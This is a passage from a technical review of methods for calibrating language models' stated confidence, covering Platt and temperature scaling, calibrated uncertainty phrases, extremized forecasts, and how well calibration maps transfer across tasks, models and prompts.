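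The flexible methods worked poorly on small groups. In a group of 25 cases, isotonic regression output only probabilities of 0 and 1. Platt scaling also failed at first, because a standard search for its parameters raised the slope to almost 80,000 in one nearly separable group. Limiting the size of each step in the search fixed this and lowered the average ECE on that split from 0.139 to 0.078.

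Clipping also affected the temperature fitted to Laya's probabilities. These had been rounded to four decimals, so many were exactly 0, and Khan and Misri had to replace the zeros before fitting. For questions with many options, the best temperature ranged from 2.25 to 4.20 depending on the replacement, but the average ECE after calibration hardly changed.

Khan and Misri then set a threshold on confidence so that at most about 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With the original scores, this rule accepted 6.9% of answers. After temperature scaling within each group, it accepted 46.3%. But a separate threshold for each group on the original scores accepted 45.4%, so nearly all the gain came from treating the groups separately. The error rates were slightly above the target in both cases.

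In these results, "correct" means agreeing with the model that wrote the cases, whose labels may be wrong. A second model agreed with 1,028 of the 1,065 labels, and using only those cases led to the same conclusions. But two models can share the same mistakes, so their agreement does not establish the true error rate.

### Calibrating phrases

Some models and most people express uncertainty in words. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) argues that a phrase such as "likely" covers a range of probabilities, and therefore represents each phrase as a distribution over probabilities from 0 to 1. "Maybe", for example, could be a broad distribution centred on 0.5.

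Their calibration map replaces phrases with other phrases. For an overconfident speaker, it might change 30% of uses of "likely" to "maybe". They calculate how much each swap would change the calibration error, then choose the combination that should reduce the error most, with a penalty for changing how often each phrase occurs. This is an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to move quantities from one set of places to another that minimises a total, such as the distance moved.

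They tested the method on three models from 2024, with half the questions for fitting and half for testing. The models chose from 12 phrases, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. For Platt scaling and histogram binning, Wang and colleagues replaced each phrase with the mean of its distribution. These are the ECEs on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Accuracy | No map | Platt scaling | Histogram binning | Replacing phrases |
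|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

No method was best for every model. After calibration, the Brier scores were all 0.20 or 0.21. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have scored 0.22 or 0.23, so the phrases were only slightly useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On easier science questions, GPT-4o's phrases were already fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.07, and no calibration map lowered that error.

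The models were better calibrated when they expressed confidence in phrases than in numbers. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.52, compared with 0.22 for its phrases. The main advantage of replacing phrases is that people can follow the result. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to radiologists' reports, where advice to write "may" instead of "present" is easier to act on than a fitted curve.

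### Maps that use more than the score

Since a map of the score alone can't separate answers with the same stated confidence, some recent methods give the map more information.

In *Adaptive Platt Scaling with Causal Interpretations for Self-Reflective Language Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2025) calibrate a language model that first answers a question and then evaluates its own answer. They treat the step from answering to evaluating as a change of population, and adjust the temperature by comparing the two sets of predictions. They report better calibration on question-answering tasks that require reasoning.

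Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, use the text instead. Language models often score summaries for qualities such as completeness and faithfulness. Running one on every summary is expensive, so Liu and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the scores from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Their calibration method, group isotonic regression binning, clusters texts with similar embeddings and fits a separate isotonic curve in each cluster, with straight lines between the steps.

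The target here is a score between 0 and 1, rather than an outcome of 0 or 1. Isotonic regression works the same way, because it sets each block's level to the block's average target. Calibration now means that the judge's scores average 0.85 for summaries with a predicted score of 0.85.

For individual summaries, the method had the lowest ECE, sometimes tied, on all six qualities tested. It was only slightly better than an earlier method that used bins inside clusters. Relative to no calibration, it improved 1 − ECE by an average of 2.7%, compared with 2.2% for the earlier method. On multiple-choice questions, with two models and two prompts, ordinary Platt scaling had the lowest ECE in all four settings. Isotonic curves within clusters had the lowest Brier score in all four and the lowest error within clusters in three. Choosing a method by overall ECE alone would have favoured Platt scaling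 and missed the errors within clusters. These clusters do not overlap, whereas the groups in multicalibration can.

Liu and colleagues also calibrated a model judge's faithfulness scores against human ratings.

| Calibration | ECE | Error within clusters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.052 |
| Bins within clusters | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| Isotonic curves within clusters | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.060 |

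The paper concludes that calibration improved agreement with people on all three measures. Its results support this for binning, but isotonic regression gave a worse Brier score than no calibration. As with CalArena's histograms, the method with the lowest ECE lost information that mattered for individual cases.

### Forecasts that stay too close to 0.5

Language models also forecast events, and their forecasts are often too close to 0.5. Averaging several forecasts, a common way to reduce noise, can make this worse, because an average of calibrated forecasts tends to be underconfident. A simple remedy is to multiply the log-odds by a number above 1.

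*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that combines ten forecasts from language-model agents, using another agent to check where they disagree. The system then multiplies the log-odds of the combined forecast by √3, or about 1.73, a value that earlier researchers had proposed for combined forecasts. This changes a forecast of 0.6 to 0.67, and 0.8 to 0.92. The paper calls this Platt scaling, but because it has no intercept, it is temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.58. On 498 questions, the scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The median forecast of a group of human experts scored 0.1110, but the difference between this and the system's scaled score is too small to be statistically clear.

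The human medians were also underconfident, so hedging is not peculiar to language models. Their best-fitting multiplier was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AI system.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same multiplier made averaged forecasts less accurate, raising their Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also made forecasts for a statement and its negation less consistent. If a model gives both a probability of 0.6, the probabilities sum to 1.2 instead of 1, and stretching the log-odds raises the sum to 1.34. Using a multiplier from another study assumes the same degree of underconfidence, which can be checked only on resolved questions.

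Fitting the calibration map on suitable data is more reliable. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.104 to 0.034, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.038. Both reduced the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, compared with 0.061 for the human baseline. The area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.72, far below the human baseline's 0.96. Most of the remaining gap in Brier score therefore came from the model being worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

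A calibration map can also greatly improve bad forecasts without making them useful. *Change My View?* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, to predict whether a participant in an online debate would mark an argument as having changed their view. Rescaling the model's probabilities using a small amount of data cut the Brier score from 0.312 to 0.238, still 3% worse than the study's reference forecast.

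### Using a map on another task, model or prompt

Language models do many tasks, so a single calibration map that worked for all of them would be useful. *AIA Forecaster* tested whether a map transfers to different questions by fitting three of the classical maps either on the same set of questions, leaving out the one to be forecast, or on a different set. The Brier score without correction was 0.1140.

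| Map | Fitted on the same set | Fitted on another set |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear calibration (least squares) | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

All three maps still helped, but Platt scaling lost about half its benefit and isotonic regression lost most of it. Linear calibration lost little because its benefit was already small.

The loss was much larger in Shen's study, where the two tasks differed more. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Using one temperature for all the pairs of model and task where temperature scaling was feasible gave an average ECE of 0.157. Using a separate temperature for each task reduced this only to 0.155, but using one for each pair reduced it to 0.072.

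Shen also chose confidence thresholds on ARC that should have kept the error rate among accepted answers below 20%. On TruthfulQA, the same thresholds let the error rate exceed this limit for all five models tested, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Calibrating each task separately first reduced Gemma3-12B's excess from 13 points to 1, but Llama3.1-8B stayed about 30 points over the limit because its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

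Even closely related tasks can need different maps. Claude Opus 5's calibration error on Igoe and colleagues' hypotheses was 0.33 for the effects of drugs on genes, but only 0.08 for links between genetic variants and traits. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) handles such differences by fitting one Platt curve to questions from nine sources and adding a separate intercept for each source. Its model tended to be overconfident on questions from a prediction market and underconfident on questions from a database of economic statistics. A penalty keeps the extra intercepts small unless the data clearly support larger ones, so the other sources mostly determine the map for a source with few questions.

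The form of the input also matters. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was not very robust to changes in the prompt asking for it, though larger models were more stable. In Shen's smaller test of three models, a new prompt did not change the main pattern of overconfidence. Khan and Misri converted Laya's input texts to capital letters, which lowered accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised the average ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A histogram map fitted on the normal texts reduced the average ECE on the capitalised texts to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalised texts reduced it to 0.116.

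They also left out each of their seven datasets in turn and fitted the temperatures on the other six. The average ECE then fell only to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when the fitting cases came from all seven. Temperature scaling helped 31 of the 33 versions of the model when all seven datasets were used for fitting, but only 21 when one was left out.

### Where the simple maps work

The classical methods do well when the model, prompt and task stay fixed and someone has graded a few hundred answers reliably. In Shen's study, Platt scaling with 200 questions lowered the ECE for 21 of the 22 pairs. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, whose ECE was already low and rose from 0.023 to 0.033.

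Platt scaling's intercept was essential for the weakest models. Gemma3-1B was right on 26% of the ARC questions but nearly always stated a high confidence. Temperature scaling can lower such confidences only as far as 0.5, so it left an ECE of 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.030. The same limit affected eight of the 22 pairs.

A calibrated probability near the base rate can still be useful, because it shows that the user should not rely on the model alone. Shen turned this into a rule for deciding when a model may answer without human review. The rule calculates an upper limit on the error rate from the number of errors among the 200 labelled answers. This limit holds with 95% confidence if new questions come from the same population. With a maximum error rate of 20%, only three of the 22 pairs qualified. Qwen2.5-14B was allowed to answer 99.8% of the ARC questions and got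 8% of those wrong. On TruthfulQA, it was allowed to answer only 44% and got 14% of those wrong. With a maximum of 10%, no pairs qualified, partly because 200 labelled answers are too few to establish such a low error rate with confidence.
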